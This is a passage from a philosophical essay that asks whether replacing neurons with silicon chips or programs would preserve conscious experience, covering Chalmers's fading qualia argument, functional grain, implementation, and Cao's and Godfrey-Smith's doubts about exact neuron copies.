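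The opponent doesn't have to supply a complete theory of consciousness. They could defend what Saad calls the biological requirement, that under the laws of nature nothing can have an experience without having a biological state, and leave open what else experience needs. He distinguishes several views that imply this requirement. Experiences might be biological states, or biological states might be enough to produce them. On hybrid views, experience depends on both something biological and something else, such as a relation to the environment. On a "tethered" view, experience depends directly on something non-biological, such as function, that the laws of nature allow only biological systems to have.

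Saad proposes the biological requirement as a way to organise the evidence about whether machines could be conscious, without defending it himself. It suits that purpose but is much less useful for deciding between replacements. A woman with one chip in her brain still has billions of living neurons, so she plainly has biological states, and she would still have them if a circuit replaced an entire region. Even if neuron-like hardware replaced her whole brain, she might still have a living heart and liver. For the requirement to distinguish replacements that preserve consciousness from those that don't, somebody has to say *which* biological states are necessary and how much of the brain has to be in them.

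### Must the opponent be able to state the principle?

One reply to the demand for a principle is that a difference can be real even if nobody can yet say what it is. Ships' surgeons had good reason to give sailors lemons rather than vinegar long before anyone had heard of vitamin C. Both are sour, but the surgeons were right not to treat them as equivalent just because they couldn't name the relevant difference.

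This is a good reply to anyone who argues that no principle exists because nobody has found one. The science of consciousness is young, and philosophers probably can't yet list every property that matters. So Chalmers's remark that the functional level is the only principled place to draw a line should be read as a claim about the proposals so far, unless he can show that no other proposal could work.

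But the surgeons had evidence of a difference to explain, since the sailors who got lemons recovered. The opponent of silicon has no such evidence, because the patient would say she feels fine whether or not the silicon had ended her experience. So the reply shows that the opponent doesn't have to state the principle now, but the opponent still has to give some reason to think there is one. Without that reason, the opponent is entitled to say only that silicon *might* end experience, not that it would.

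The size of this concession depends on what we should assume in the absence of evidence, and Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about that. Pober assumes by default that a material cannot support consciousness until there is some reason to think it can, and he applies this to current computer chips. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept that consciousness doesn't need our particular substrate, we have no good reason to draw the line at any one place. Someone who excludes silicon would have to argue that it can't support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour, or that it has some other disadvantage compared with carbon.

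Pober's default looks reasonable when we are considering an unfamiliar material and have nothing else to go on. It is much less useful to someone who has granted, for the sake of argument, that the chips could do everything neurons do. The fading argument is supposed to provide the sort of reason Pober asks for. Pober can still reject it, because he thinks no silicon part could do everything a neuron does. An opponent of the argument who accepts that such a part is possible has to find the mistake somewhere else, and a default assumption doesn't help her find it.

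She might also say that experience is identical to a certain biochemical process, and that such identities need no further explanation. She would then not have to explain why the process gives rise to experience, but she would still need evidence that experience is this process and not another.

### Does the functionalist owe a line too?

Another reply is that Chalmers needs a principle too. He thinks that some changes to a brain would alter experience and others would not, so he has to justify his choice of functional grain, just as his opponent has to justify a choice of chemistry.

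This is a fair complaint, and it weakens the argument for functionalism by elimination. Finding a fault in biochemistry, life and each of the other candidates would support function only if function had first met the same four conditions. Function can be named without mentioning consciousness, and ordinary turnover poses little problem for it at the level of neurons, since new proteins generally do what the old ones did. It is much less clear whether function has enough independent support.

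But Chalmers does have a reason for tying experience to function. If experience depends on function, as he thinks judgements about experience do, then the two change together and nobody ends up like Joe, whose judgements don't match his experience. An opponent can reject this reason by denying that experience and judgement have to match, but Chalmers didn't invent it to allow silicon replacements.

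So the complaint removes any presumption in favour of function, but it doesn't support biochemistry, because the lack of full support for one claim about what experience depends on is no evidence for another. The opponent still needs her own reason to think that experience depends on something the chip leaves out, and it has to be strong enough to make Joe's mistakes believable.

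## Can the line be drawn at functional organisation?

The functionalist's rule is that a replacement preserves experience if it preserves the brain's relevant causal organisation. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) lists changes that leave this organisation intact, such as stretching the system, replacing a small part with another that does the same local job, or replacing one kind of link between parts with another, as when an electrical connection replaces a mechanical one in a telephone exchange. Most properties don't survive all such changes. For example, if metal parts gradually replaced a stomach and preserved its causal organisation, digestion would end at some point because no food would be broken down. Chalmers thinks experience does survive, because of the fading and dancing qualia arguments.

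The rule permits ordinary turnover because new proteins perform the same functions as the old ones. It also explains why turnover is harmless, whereas a rule about neurons might have to make an exception for it. Since the rule doesn't refer to any material, nobody could have designed it just to include or exclude silicon.

The rule has some support from outside the replacement arguments. Octopuses plausibly feel pain, although their nervous systems are very different from ours, which suggests that pain doesn't depend too closely on how a body is built. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, calls this kind of reasoning the most common defence of functionalism. But octopuses and humans share only a rough organisation, in which injury causes a state that leads to avoidance and protection of the wound. So the octopus case supports the rule at a coarse grain, while Chalmers's arguments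 hold function fixed at the level of neurons. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* adds that we can't tell whether an octopus's pain feels like ours unless we already assume that the same functional role brings the same feeling.

### Two circuits with the same behaviour

Two small logic circuits show why grain matters. A logic gate's output is on (1) or off (0) depending on its inputs. An AND gate is on when both its inputs are on, and an OR gate when at least one is. One circuit computes "a AND (b OR c)" with two gates, and the other computes the equivalent "(a AND b) OR (a AND c)" with three. The table gives the state of each inner gate for every possible input, once the circuits have settled.

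| a b c | Two-gate circuit: b OR c | Three-gate circuit: a AND b | Three-gate circuit: a AND c | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two circuits are functional isomorphs if we describe each as a single component with three inputs, but not if we describe them gate by gate. They also fail differently. If the inner gate of the first circuit sticks at off, the output is always off, but if "a AND b" sticks at off in the second, the output is still right whenever a and c are on.

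Suppose a brain region is organised like the first circuit and a surgeon replaces it with one organised like the second, a case of replacement 6. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the replacement preserves the organisation at the coarse grain but changes it at the fine grain. The rule doesn't determine whether this replacement is safe until the functionalist chooses a grain.

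### Does Chalmers's rule pick out one level?

Chalmers requires a grain fine enough to determine a system's behavioural capacities and dispositions. The single-component description of the circuits meets this requirement, since their behaviour is the last column of the table, and so would a description of the gates or of every transistor. The requirement therefore sets a minimum grain but allows any finer one. Chalmers doesn't claim more than this, and he allows that a level coarser than neurons might also work.

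If a mind depended only on the simplest organisation that could produce the system's behaviour, functionalism would turn into behaviourism, the view that a mind is just a set of dispositions to behave. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains how this could happen. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose a system implements two automata, one a more detailed version of the other, and either would produce its behaviour. A functionalist might dismiss the extra detail as irrelevant, just as functionalists dismiss the chemistry inside a neuron. But according to a mathematical theorem, any two finite-state automata with the same input-output behaviour both implement some simpler one. So if the extra detail never matters, systems that behave alike have the same mind.

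Chalmers says that the functionalist must either reject the principle that extra detail is irrelevant or stop basing minds on automata of this kind. He prefers descriptions with many interacting components. This helps, but a brain described as a hundred billion components can also be described as one component with a vast number of states, so he still needs a reason why the division into components matters to experience. In the 2012 paper he asks for a grain that determines "the causation of behavior". This separates the two circuits, because their gates cause the output in different ways, but their transistors do too, so the criterion gives no reason to choose gates over transistors.

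*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) says a complete answer would identify the "critical level" of description, where anything coarser leaves out differences that matter to consciousness and anything finer adds differences that don't. Computational functionalists, who think that the right computation is enough for a mind, place this level at the algorithm, the steps by which a system gets from input to output. Our two circuits compute the same function by different algorithms, so on this view they could differ in ways that matter to consciousness. But an algorithm can itself be described in more or less detail, since "a AND b" can be one step or several. A computer's designers settle this by building it to run a particular set of instructions. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* argues that the brain probably has no separate level of software, because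 maintaining one would use energy and a brain never needs to load new programs.

The argument about Joe, the man whose experience has faded without his judging so, may help to choose the grain at which functional organisation matters. Suppose a surgeon replaces part of a woman's visual cortex with a circuit that is organised differently inside. Other parts of her brain form her judgements about what she sees, and those judgements stay the same. If her visual experience had faded, she would be as badly mistaken as Joe. So anyone who finds Joe's case implausible has about as much reason to accept that this circuit preserves experience as to accept that neuron-sized chips do, which suggests a grain coarser than neurons. However, this reasoning gets weaker as the replaced region grows, because if the circuit takes over the parts with which she makes judgements, there may be nobody left to be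 mistaken.

### The cost of a coarse grain

The most extreme substitution would replace the whole brain with something that preserves only its behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block described a machine of roughly this kind. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation and keep those in which the machine's side reads like a sensible person's. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and types the next line. Block used it to argue that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in intelligence because they process information differently.

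Block's example was about intelligence, but it is at least as awkward for a coarse-grained functionalism about experience. If the list also covered everything Dave could see and do at the basketball game, the machine would be his functional isomorph at that grain, and the functionalist would have to say that looking up entries in a list gave it Dave's headache.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If so, its behaviour doesn't match a person's, and the example doesn't count against a coarse grain. Another reply concerns the machine's size. Schwitzgebel calculates that a table covering only five minutes of Chinese, at one character a second, would need about 10<sup>1000</sup> pages, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. He thinks intuitions formed on familiar things may be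 worthless for something so large. A functionalist could add that no such machine will ever be a counterexample, since organisational invariance is about what the actual laws of nature allow.

This is a reasonable defence against the whole-brain machine, but small look-up tables are easy to build. The chip that replaces a single neuron might contain one, listing what to send for each pattern of recent inputs. A rule set at the level of neurons allows this, because it ignores what happens inside each component. So the functionalist who rejects Block's machine accepts a table in place of one neuron but not in place of the whole brain. He needs a reason for saying that, at some point between the two, too much of the organisation has gone. Chalmers makes a similar demand of people who object to silicon.

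### The cost of accepting any realizer

Defining functional organisation at the level of neurons excludes Block's machine, but it allows some very strange realizers. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block imagines that the government of China agrees to realize a human mind for an hour, with a billion people each playing a small part and together controlling an artificial body. He thinks it is at least initially doubtful that there is anything it is like to be this system. Searle raised a similar objection using systems of water pipes and wind machines.

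Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that a billion people are far too few. Sayan (1987) reports in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* that they put the number needed at 10<sup>30,000,000</sup> or more, which nobody can picture well enough to have an intuition about. But the argument originally targeted a version of functionalism that treats each state of the whole mind as a unit. If each person instead stood in for one neuron, about 10<sup>11</sup> people would be enough. That is more people than have ever been alive at once, but it is easy to picture a full stadium and imagine adding more people.

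Chalmers replies that neurons are no more intuitive a basis for experience than people or pipes. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the strangeness of the population as proof that it feels nothing. But it doesn't make the population as good a candidate as a brain, since each of us knows from our own case that a brain can produce experience. The positive reason to think the population is conscious has to come from the fading argument, which works equally well with people in place of chips.

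Chalmers then extends the series by supposing that, once people have replaced all the neurons, two of the people can "double up", with one taking over both jobs and keeping a written record of each neuron's state. After enough repetitions, a single clerk is left with records for all the neurons. To update a neuron, he reads the records of the neurons that affect it, works out its next state and writes it down. Chalmers accepts that this system would have the original experiences. The clerk himself wouldn't, any more than he would share the experiences of an ant that crawled into his skull.

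Someone who accepted replacing neurons with people might reasonably reject doubling up. A person who replaced a neuron still acted on the neurons or people around her, and they still acted on her. After doubling up, two records affect each other only when the clerk reads one and changes the other. Chalmers thinks this is enough, because if the first record had been different, the second would have changed differently. Someone who disagrees has to say what sort of causal connection experience needs. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the causal structure of the hardware itself, is one attempt.

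The clerk is also extremely slow. Miłkowski (2011) criticises Chalmers's formal descriptions for leaving out features of real computing systems, such as timing, that matter in research on cognition. If the organisation includes the brain's actual speeds, the clerk lacks it, but a fast enough computer might have it.

### When does a computer have the organisation?

A conventional computer simulating a brain does the clerk's job with a processor and electronic memory. Critics object that a description is not the thing described. As Schwitzgebel reports the objection, a computational model of a hurricane doesn't get anyone wet, and a model of an oven doesn't cook a turkey. Chalmers replies that wind and air are part of what a hurricane is, so anything without them isn't a hurricane. The hurricane example doesn't settle whether experience also requires particular materials, which is the question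 at issue.

Even on Chalmers's view, though, a description isn't enough. A file listing all of Dave's neurons and their connections could sit on a disk without anything in it affecting anything else. The program has to be running, and the machine running it has to *implement* the organisation. Its physical states must correspond to the states in the formal description, so that whenever one state leads to another in the description, the first state's physical counterpart reliably causes the second's. Chalmers also requires each component to have its own physical region. In a simulation, each neuron therefore needs a separate place in memory, whose contents depend on the contents of the other places as the neuron depended on its neighbours.

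When a processor updates neurons in turn, some records halfway through a round describe the present moment and others the one before, a combination that may never have occurred in the brain. To avoid this, the program can work out every new value from a saved copy of the old ones, and we can match the computer with the brain only at the end of each round. Chalmers's definition seems to allow this. He also admits that requiring separate regions may be too strict, because ordinary computers move data around in memory while a program runs.

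The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that it is much too easy for a physical object to implement a computation. Suppose an abstract machine alternates between states A and B, and a rock is observed from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can label its states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and the rest "B". The rock has then gone through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine would. By the same method, it can implement any finite-state automaton without inputs. If the right computation were enough for a mind, the rock would therefore have a mind.

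Chalmers replies that the rock only happened to go through those states. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state with neither label. A real implementation must make the right transition from each state however it got there, including transitions that never come up on a particular run. But he found that this requirement is still too weak for simple automata. Any system with a clock and a dial satisfies it for every automaton without inputs. Even with inputs, a machine that always prints zero counts as implementing a program that tests whether numbers are prime and then prints zero anyway, provided the machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs.

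Requiring many separate components makes the condition far harder to meet. With 1,000 components that can each be in ten states, there are 10<sup>1000</sup> possible combinations, and each must lead to the right next one, so no rock will meet the condition by chance. The exceptions Chalmers found are enormous. In one with three components, each component copies the contents of all three at every step, so after a hundred steps the system is about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original size. He thinks systems like this shouldn't count, but leaves open exactly what rules them out.

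Recent work suggests that the problem remains. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem on which any algorithm can be matched with any network that meets some minimal assumptions, if we are free enough in how we translate between them. The match even holds when someone intervenes on the network. So a functionalist has to restrict the translations as well as require the right causal relations. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) proposes identifying the relevant organisation from the system's own dynamics and testing it with interventions. If this could be made to work, it would also help with the problem of grain, because the level of organisation would no longer depend on who describes the system.

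A similar example raises a different problem. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes a device that counts as an AND gate or an OR gate depending on what uses its output. Suppose its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. The device is an AND gate if high means "true" and an OR gate if low means "true". This is a problem for anyone who thinks experience depends on which of the two the device computes. It doesn't affect functional organisation, because the voltages depend on one another in the same way whatever we call them.

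A more worrying objection is that Chalmers's reply to Putnam makes experience depend on things that never happen. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a limited period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a program on a given run. The rock then differs from the computer only in what it would have done in other circumstances, and experience presumably depends on what actually occurs.

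This objection can become a substitution argument against functionalism. Suppose one of Dave's neurons is going to stay silent for the next second anyway, and a surgeon replaces it with a glass bead for that second. The rest of his brain does what it would have done, but his functional organisation has changed, because the neuron would have fired if stimulated and the bead would not. It is hard to believe that this affects what he feels. But the surgeon could do the same with every silent neuron, and then replace the active ones with devices that fire on a fixed schedule that happens to match when the neurons would have fired. The result is in effect a recording of Dave's brain. Chalmers says that a videotape of his life could go through the same states as he does without being a cognitive system, so he has to say what happens to experience as the replacements progress from a single bead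 to a full recording.

He can give a reply that someone who thinks experience depends on biochemistry cannot. If judging also depends on what a system would do in other circumstances, Dave's judgements disappear along with his experience, and nobody in the series ends up like Joe. But the series must still contain either a sudden break or a gradual loss, even though every physical event that we might expect to matter goes on as before.

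### The replacements this line allows

The table applies the rule to the eight replacements at three possible grains, still assuming that each part works as described. Organisational invariance gives a sufficient condition for keeping the same experience, so it doesn't imply that experience would end if a replacement changed the organisation.

| Replacement | Behaviour only | Neurons | Molecules |
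|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An atom for another of the same element | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| 2. A protein for a fresh copy | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| 3. A protein for a different molecule with the same local effect | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved, if each molecule counts as one part |
| 4. A chemical synapse for an electronic link | Preserved | Preserved | Not guaranteed |
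| 5. A neuron for a chip | Preserved | Preserved | Not guaranteed |
| 6. A region for a circuit with the same boundary signals | Preserved | Only if the circuit also matches the region's neurons | Not guaranteed |
| 7. The brain for hardware organised like its neurons | Preserved | Preserved | Not guaranteed |
| 8. The brain for a program on a conventional computer | Preserved | Preserved, if the running program implements the organisation | Not guaranteed |

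The standard in the first column also accepts Block's look-up machine, which is a good reason not to choose that standard. The middle column is closest to Chalmers's view. It requires the electronic link in case 4 to reproduce every effect the synapse had on other cells, including nearby neurons if the transmitter normally drifts to them.

The last column leaves the replacements that use electronics in doubt, but this doesn't support the view that only living tissue can be conscious. The program in case 8 falls short at that grain only because it stores a description of each neuron rather than each molecule. A program that tracked every molecule and implemented all their interactions would meet the condition on an ordinary computer.

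## Could an artificial part do exactly what a neuron does?

So far, we have assumed that each replacement part does exactly what the original neuron did. The philosophers Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith think no silicon part could do this. If they are right, the series of functional isomorphs from Dave to Robot can't exist, and the fading argument fails whatever we conclude about Joe.

Opponents of Chalmers usually argue, as Block does, that the realizer could matter to experience even if a chip matched a neuron's function perfectly. Godfrey-Smith, by contrast, presents his own view as a kind of functionalism in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016). He thinks silicon would function differently from a neuron.

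His doubt about whether "the same organisation" has a definite meaning also applies to living neurons, since a neuron doesn't respond exactly the same way twice. That doubt alone is no reason to treat a chip differently from a new living cell. The case against silicon also requires showing that the laws of nature prevent a chip from matching a neuron closely enough.

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that what a part has to do limits what it can be made of, and that brains do far more than philosophers have usually assumed. One of her examples is a green brain. The brain's greyish pink colour has no function, and being green would not in itself stop a brain from working. But there is probably no set of materials that looks green when assembled and does everything a brain does. If so, the laws of nature rule out a green functional duplicate of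 the brain.

### What a chip would have to match

The chip has to get the timing right. Pober and Schwitzgebel point out that the speed of a signal depends on the lengths of the neuron's branches, and that small differences in timing can have large effects downstream. Cao adds that the whole neuron may not be the right unit to copy. A single dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives signals, can produce local spikes and release transmitter nearby while rarely affecting the cell body. A chip that reproduced only the neuron's main output would omit this local activity.

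The chip also has to respond to the right chemicals. A neuron's membrane contains tens of thousands of ion channels, which control whether an electrical impulse travels along the cell, and different channels are sensitive to different substances. The chip has to react to anything in the surrounding fluid that would have changed the neuron's behaviour, though it doesn't need channels of its own to do so.

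Some signals don't travel along the brain's wiring. Nitric oxide, for example, is a small molecule that passes through cell membranes and spreads through the tissue. Godfrey-Smith reports that such molecules affect how synapses change and where a neuron's receptors are, and that blood vessels and glial cells also release and absorb them. The chip would therefore have to exchange nitric oxide with cells that have no synapse with it. Block, whom Godfrey-Smith quotes, also mentions gap junctions, which are direct openings between neurons through which many kinds of molecule flow.

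Glial cells probably matter as well. Cao cites evidence that astrocytes, a type of glial cell, help to regulate synapses and directly control startle responses in fruit flies. Replacing the glia along with the neurons would not be enough, because neurons also respond to how much blood arrives and what it carries. The brain's signals are also hard to separate from the processes that keep its cells alive. ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, also carries signals between them. A battery-powered chip would not need ATP as fuel but would still have to detect and release it.

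Finally, a neuron changes as it works. A signal can change it internally without making it fire, so that it responds differently to the next signal. Cao therefore suggests counting these internal changes as part of a neuron's output. Godfrey-Smith thinks this sensitivity to history gives animals useful raw material for learning, whereas engineers design computers to change as little as possible with ordinary use. A chip could have a memory and a program for updating itself, but its designers would have to know which of the neuron's changes to include.

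No single item on this list looks impossible for electronics. Sensors can detect nitric oxide, and a chip can wait before sending a signal. The difficulty is doing everything at once, as fast as a neuron and in the same space. Cao notes that simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. The laws of nature might well rule out a chip that simulates all of a neuron's molecules at that size and speed.

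But a copy doesn't always have to imitate the original's inner workings. A quartz watch keeps the same time as a pendulum clock without simulating a pendulum. Whether neurons can be copied in a similar way is an empirical question, and there is some evidence about their electrical behaviour.

### How much of a neuron can a network copy?

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, asked how large an artificial network has to be to reproduce the firing of one cortical neuron. Their target was itself a detailed computer simulation of a rat neuron, with a realistic branching shape and twelve ion channels in each section of its dendrites. They fed random input to the simulated neuron and trained networks to predict from the same input, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire.

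They first copied a much simpler model neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. That took a network with a single hidden unit, while the detailed neuron needed seven layers of 128 channels each. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, an article from the brain research centre where the three work, says this takes roughly 600 to 900 artificial units. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, a kind of glutamate receptor whose effect depends on the voltage around it, so that neighbouring synapses influence each other. When these receptors were removed from the detailed model, a network with one layer of 128 units copied it as well as the seven-layer network had copied the full version.

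The network fitted the simulated neuron well. It assigned a higher probability of a spike to a millisecond in which the neuron fired than to one in which it didn't about 99 per cent of the time. It also accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage at the cell body.

The network is still some way from duplicating a neuron. Neurons are silent most of the time, so even a low rate of false alarms adds up. In the test with the simple neuron, the researchers used a setting at which the network wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2 per cent of the silent milliseconds. That is about two false spikes a second, nearly as many as the 2.1 real spikes the neuron fired. Many of the false spikes were probably real ones that the network placed a few milliseconds too early or too late, but a replacement has to get the timing right too.

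Beniaguev and colleagues describe their figure of seven layers as an upper bound, because a smaller network might exist that their training didn't find. Their network had about 10 million adjustable parameters. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) reached the same accuracy in predicting spikes with about 53,000 parameters, using a design with internal memories that fade at different rates. Another version used about 8,000. The size of the network evidently depends a great deal on how well its design suits the job.

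These results are mildly encouraging for building the chip because they show that shortcuts exist. Even the seven-layer network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation it copied. But the simulated neuron had synapses of fixed strength and no nitric oxide, glia or blood supply. The networks copied a neuron's spikes and voltage, while Cao's argument rests largely on the other things neurons do. We also don't know how much of even the electrical complexity the brain uses, which ELSC leaves to future work.

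### How a short delay adds up

Godfrey-Smith expects small differences to accumulate as a surgeon replaces more neurons. An example with the simple neuron from the study by Beniaguev and colleagues shows how this could happen. Each excitatory input raises the neuron's voltage by 5 millivolts, and this rise decays to 5*e*<sup>−*t*/20</sup> millivolts after *t* milliseconds. Suppose the neuron fires if the total rise reaches 9 millivolts.

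A tap on the hand sends this neuron two signals. One arrives directly and the other passes through a chain of five neurons. In the original brain, the signals arrive together, the neuron's voltage rises by 10 millivolts, and it fires. A surgeon then replaces the neurons in the chain, one at a time, with chips that each respond one millisecond late.

| Chips in the chain | Delay of the second signal | Total rise when it arrives | Does the neuron fire? |
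|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 ms | 10.00 mV | Yes |
| 1 | 1 ms | 9.76 mV | Yes |
| 2 | 2 ms | 9.52 mV | Yes |
| 3 | 3 ms | 9.30 mV | Yes |
| 4 | 4 ms | 9.09 mV | Yes |
| 5 | 5 ms | 8.89 mV | No |

The first four chips don't change whether the neuron fires, but with the fifth it stops responding to the tap. The missing spike can also change how the neuron responds to the next tap, because its response depends partly on its own recent activity. The cells it would have signalled may change too.

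Real cortical neurons are probably less fragile than this one. They have thousands of inputs instead of two, and their NMDA receptors let them combine signals over tens of milliseconds.

Electronics is faster than neurons, so the chip could work out its response early and hold it back until the right moment, which would fix a constant delay. But the chip won't perfectly estimate when the neuron would have fired each time, so it will sometimes be early and sometimes late. If the five errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of one millisecond, their total has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2 milliseconds. The receiving neuron fails to fire if the two signals arrive more than about 4.5 milliseconds apart, which will now happen about one time in twenty.

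### The brain's own noise

Living neurons have errors of this kind too. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers points out that random processes affect everything a brain does, so the result of any operation falls within a range. An artificial part only has to produce a result in the same range, because the original could have produced that result too. He says that for reproducing our cognitive capacities, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". If the living neurons in the chain also varied by about a millisecond each, the original brain would miss about one tap in twenty, so the same miss rate would not count against the chips.

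Chalmers raised this point when Godfrey-Smith gave the 2023 talk. Godfrey-Smith replies that comparing single operations misses what matters. Neurons change through their normal activity, so the rules they follow are always changing, and the effects compound over time. He considers the way living systems use noise another functional difference between them and artificial ones.

The effects of small differences in firing build up in the original brain as well as in a copy. If a woman's neurons had fired slightly differently this morning, her synapses would be slightly different tonight, and presumably she would still be conscious. So if a copy gradually departs from what the original would have done, that doesn't show that anything is wrong with the copy.

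However, Godfrey-Smith is right that staying within the range on each occasion isn't enough. The chips that are always one millisecond late show why. If the neurons vary by about a millisecond, any one of them will often be that late by chance, but all five will be that late together only about once in ten thousand taps, not on every tap as the chips are. Constant errors add up instead of partly cancelling out as random ones do. Chalmers therefore needs a stronger condition, that the chip's responses vary in the same pattern as the neuron's, including how they depend on what has recently happened to it.

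This condition is harder to meet, but it doesn't require the chip to do exactly what the neuron would have done, which even the neuron might not do in the same situation again. It also partly answers the objection that "the same organisation" has no definite meaning. For noisy systems, the phrase can mean that each state leads to the next with the same probabilities. A copy's probabilities may only be close to the original's, but the brain's own variation gives a reasonable standard for how close they need to be.

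The dancing argument also needs some repair. Two noisy circuits won't stay in corresponding states for long, even if they receive the same inputs and have the same probabilities. Godfrey-Smith concludes that switching between a brain and its backup would always cause some sudden change in thought and behaviour that we could find if we looked closely enough. The surgeons could reduce the change by repeatedly copying the active circuit's state to the other one. If the only remaining effect were that Dave answered three milliseconds later, a precise timer could detect the switch, but that is very different from Dave noticing that his apple has turned blue.

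Cao discusses another reason why fine details might not matter, which she takes from the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta. Living systems keep working despite constant disturbances, so the patterns that matter may be visible only at a coarser level, as a tornado keeps its spiral shape while the air in it changes. Cao doubts that a description at that level would fit both a whole brain and something built very differently. She is more hopeful about narrow abilities, where far fewer functional properties matter.

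### If no silicon isomorph can exist

Organisational invariance is conditional. It implies that *if* a silicon system has Dave's fine-grained organisation, it has his experiences. Mogensen notes that this could be true even if the only isomorphs of a conscious brain were built from neurons, glia and the like. Cao likewise says that her argument against replacement is compatible with organisational invariance. She asks whether different materials could have a brain's organisation, and takes no position on what would follow for experience if they did.

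The principle survives, then, and would still apply to brains with slightly different living parts. But it would have no consequences for silicon, because no silicon part would do exactly what a neuron does.

Showing that one replacement is impossible wouldn't show that the others are, either. Mogensen mentions that silicon might be able to duplicate a whole brain even if it couldn't replace neurons one at a time. A single chip among living cells (replacement 5) has to fit in a neuron's space, exchange nitric oxide with the cells around it and cope with the blood supply. If hardware replaces the whole brain (7), no living cells are left inside it, so an electronic message can replace the gas. A program on a conventional computer (8) doesn't even have to fit inside a skull. If it interacts with a simulated world, it doesn't have to keep up with the real one, so the amount of computation needed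 to simulate molecules is less of a problem.

Without the intermediate cases, though, Chalmers can't use the fading argument to show that the finished system is conscious. He suggests ways to reformulate the argument for people who doubt that single neurons can be replaced.

### What approximate copies would show

If chips are only approximate copies, Joe's thinking may change along with his experience. Godfrey-Smith expects replacement to change people "First a little, then a lot", and thinks this could include fading experience. On his view, the many internal changes make the difference to experience, and the changes in behaviour are only a consequence of them.

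How much this weakens the argument depends on how different Joe becomes. If his judgements about the basketball game change as his experience fades, he isn't making the mistake that Chalmers finds so implausible. But if he differs from Dave by only a few milliseconds and his experience has still faded, he is about as wrong about it as he was when the copy was perfect. So the argument can be adapted to very close copies by adding the premise, which seems plausible, that tiny functional differences don't make large differences to experience. But if Cao is right about how much neurons do, silicon copies may never be close enough for this version to apply.

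None of this shows that replacing neurons with silicon would end experience. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that even if the usual arguments for substrate neutrality fail, a computer of present-day design might still reproduce everything that matters. In 2016 he argued only that we have no reason to think an ordinary computer could have experience relevantly similar to ours, and left aside the stronger claim that it would have none.

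An opponent of silicon replacements still has to connect the missing details to experience. Nitric oxide's effect on synapses is a good reason to think it matters to learning, but it doesn't show whether a tap on the hand would feel like anything without the gas. Godfrey-Smith tries to make that connection with his proposal about brain-wide electrical oscillations.

The opponent also can't draw a principled line at exact duplication, because a living neuron isn't an exact duplicate of itself an hour earlier.

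## Can the line be drawn at the biochemistry of neurons?

A silicon chip might not preserve experience, because experience might need the chemistry of nerve cells. People who say this can mean different things. John Searle claimed that brains have causal powers that no program has merely by being a program. Identity theorists claim that an experience *is* a certain type of neural state, just as water is H<sub>2</sub>O. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Ned Block suggests more tentatively that experience may depend on mechanisms underlying the brain's computations, such as its mixture of electrical and chemical signalling.

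These claims have different consequences for replacements 2 to 5, which swap an original part for a fresh protein, a synthetic molecule, an electronic link or a chip.

### Searle's causal powers

In Searle's Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* (Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues, 2026) lays out Searle's reasoning: a program deals only with the form of symbols, form isn't enough for meaning, and understanding requires meaning, so no program is enough for understanding. Searle meant conscious understanding, so the argument bears on experience.

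Even if the argument works, it doesn't count against a chip. The man in the room physically carries out the program, as Loginov and colleagues point out, but another device running the same program might have causal powers that he lacks. A chip that replaces a neuron detects and releases chemicals, which no program does on its own. Since Searle left open whether silicon could do a neuron's work, he had no objection in principle to a synthetic channel (3) or a chip (5). He objected only to relying on the program alone, as in replacement 8.

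His view has a more definite consequence for the electronic link (4). Loginov and colleagues imagine a variant of Haugeland's demon, which takes over from a Chinese speaker's neurotransmitters, the substances that carry signals across synapses. They think Searle would have to say that she still understands Chinese, as he did about Haugeland's original case. If they are right, the causal powers that matter don't belong to the neurotransmitters, which makes it harder to use Searle's view to defend the importance of brain chemistry.

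Loginov and colleagues suggest that Searle could distinguish the speaker from the man in the room because her words are still connected with what she sees, does and remembers, whereas the man deals only with symbols. But the words of Robot, Dave's silicon isomorph, are connected with the world in the same way, so this difference is no reason to prefer neurons to chips.

### Is an experience a neural state?

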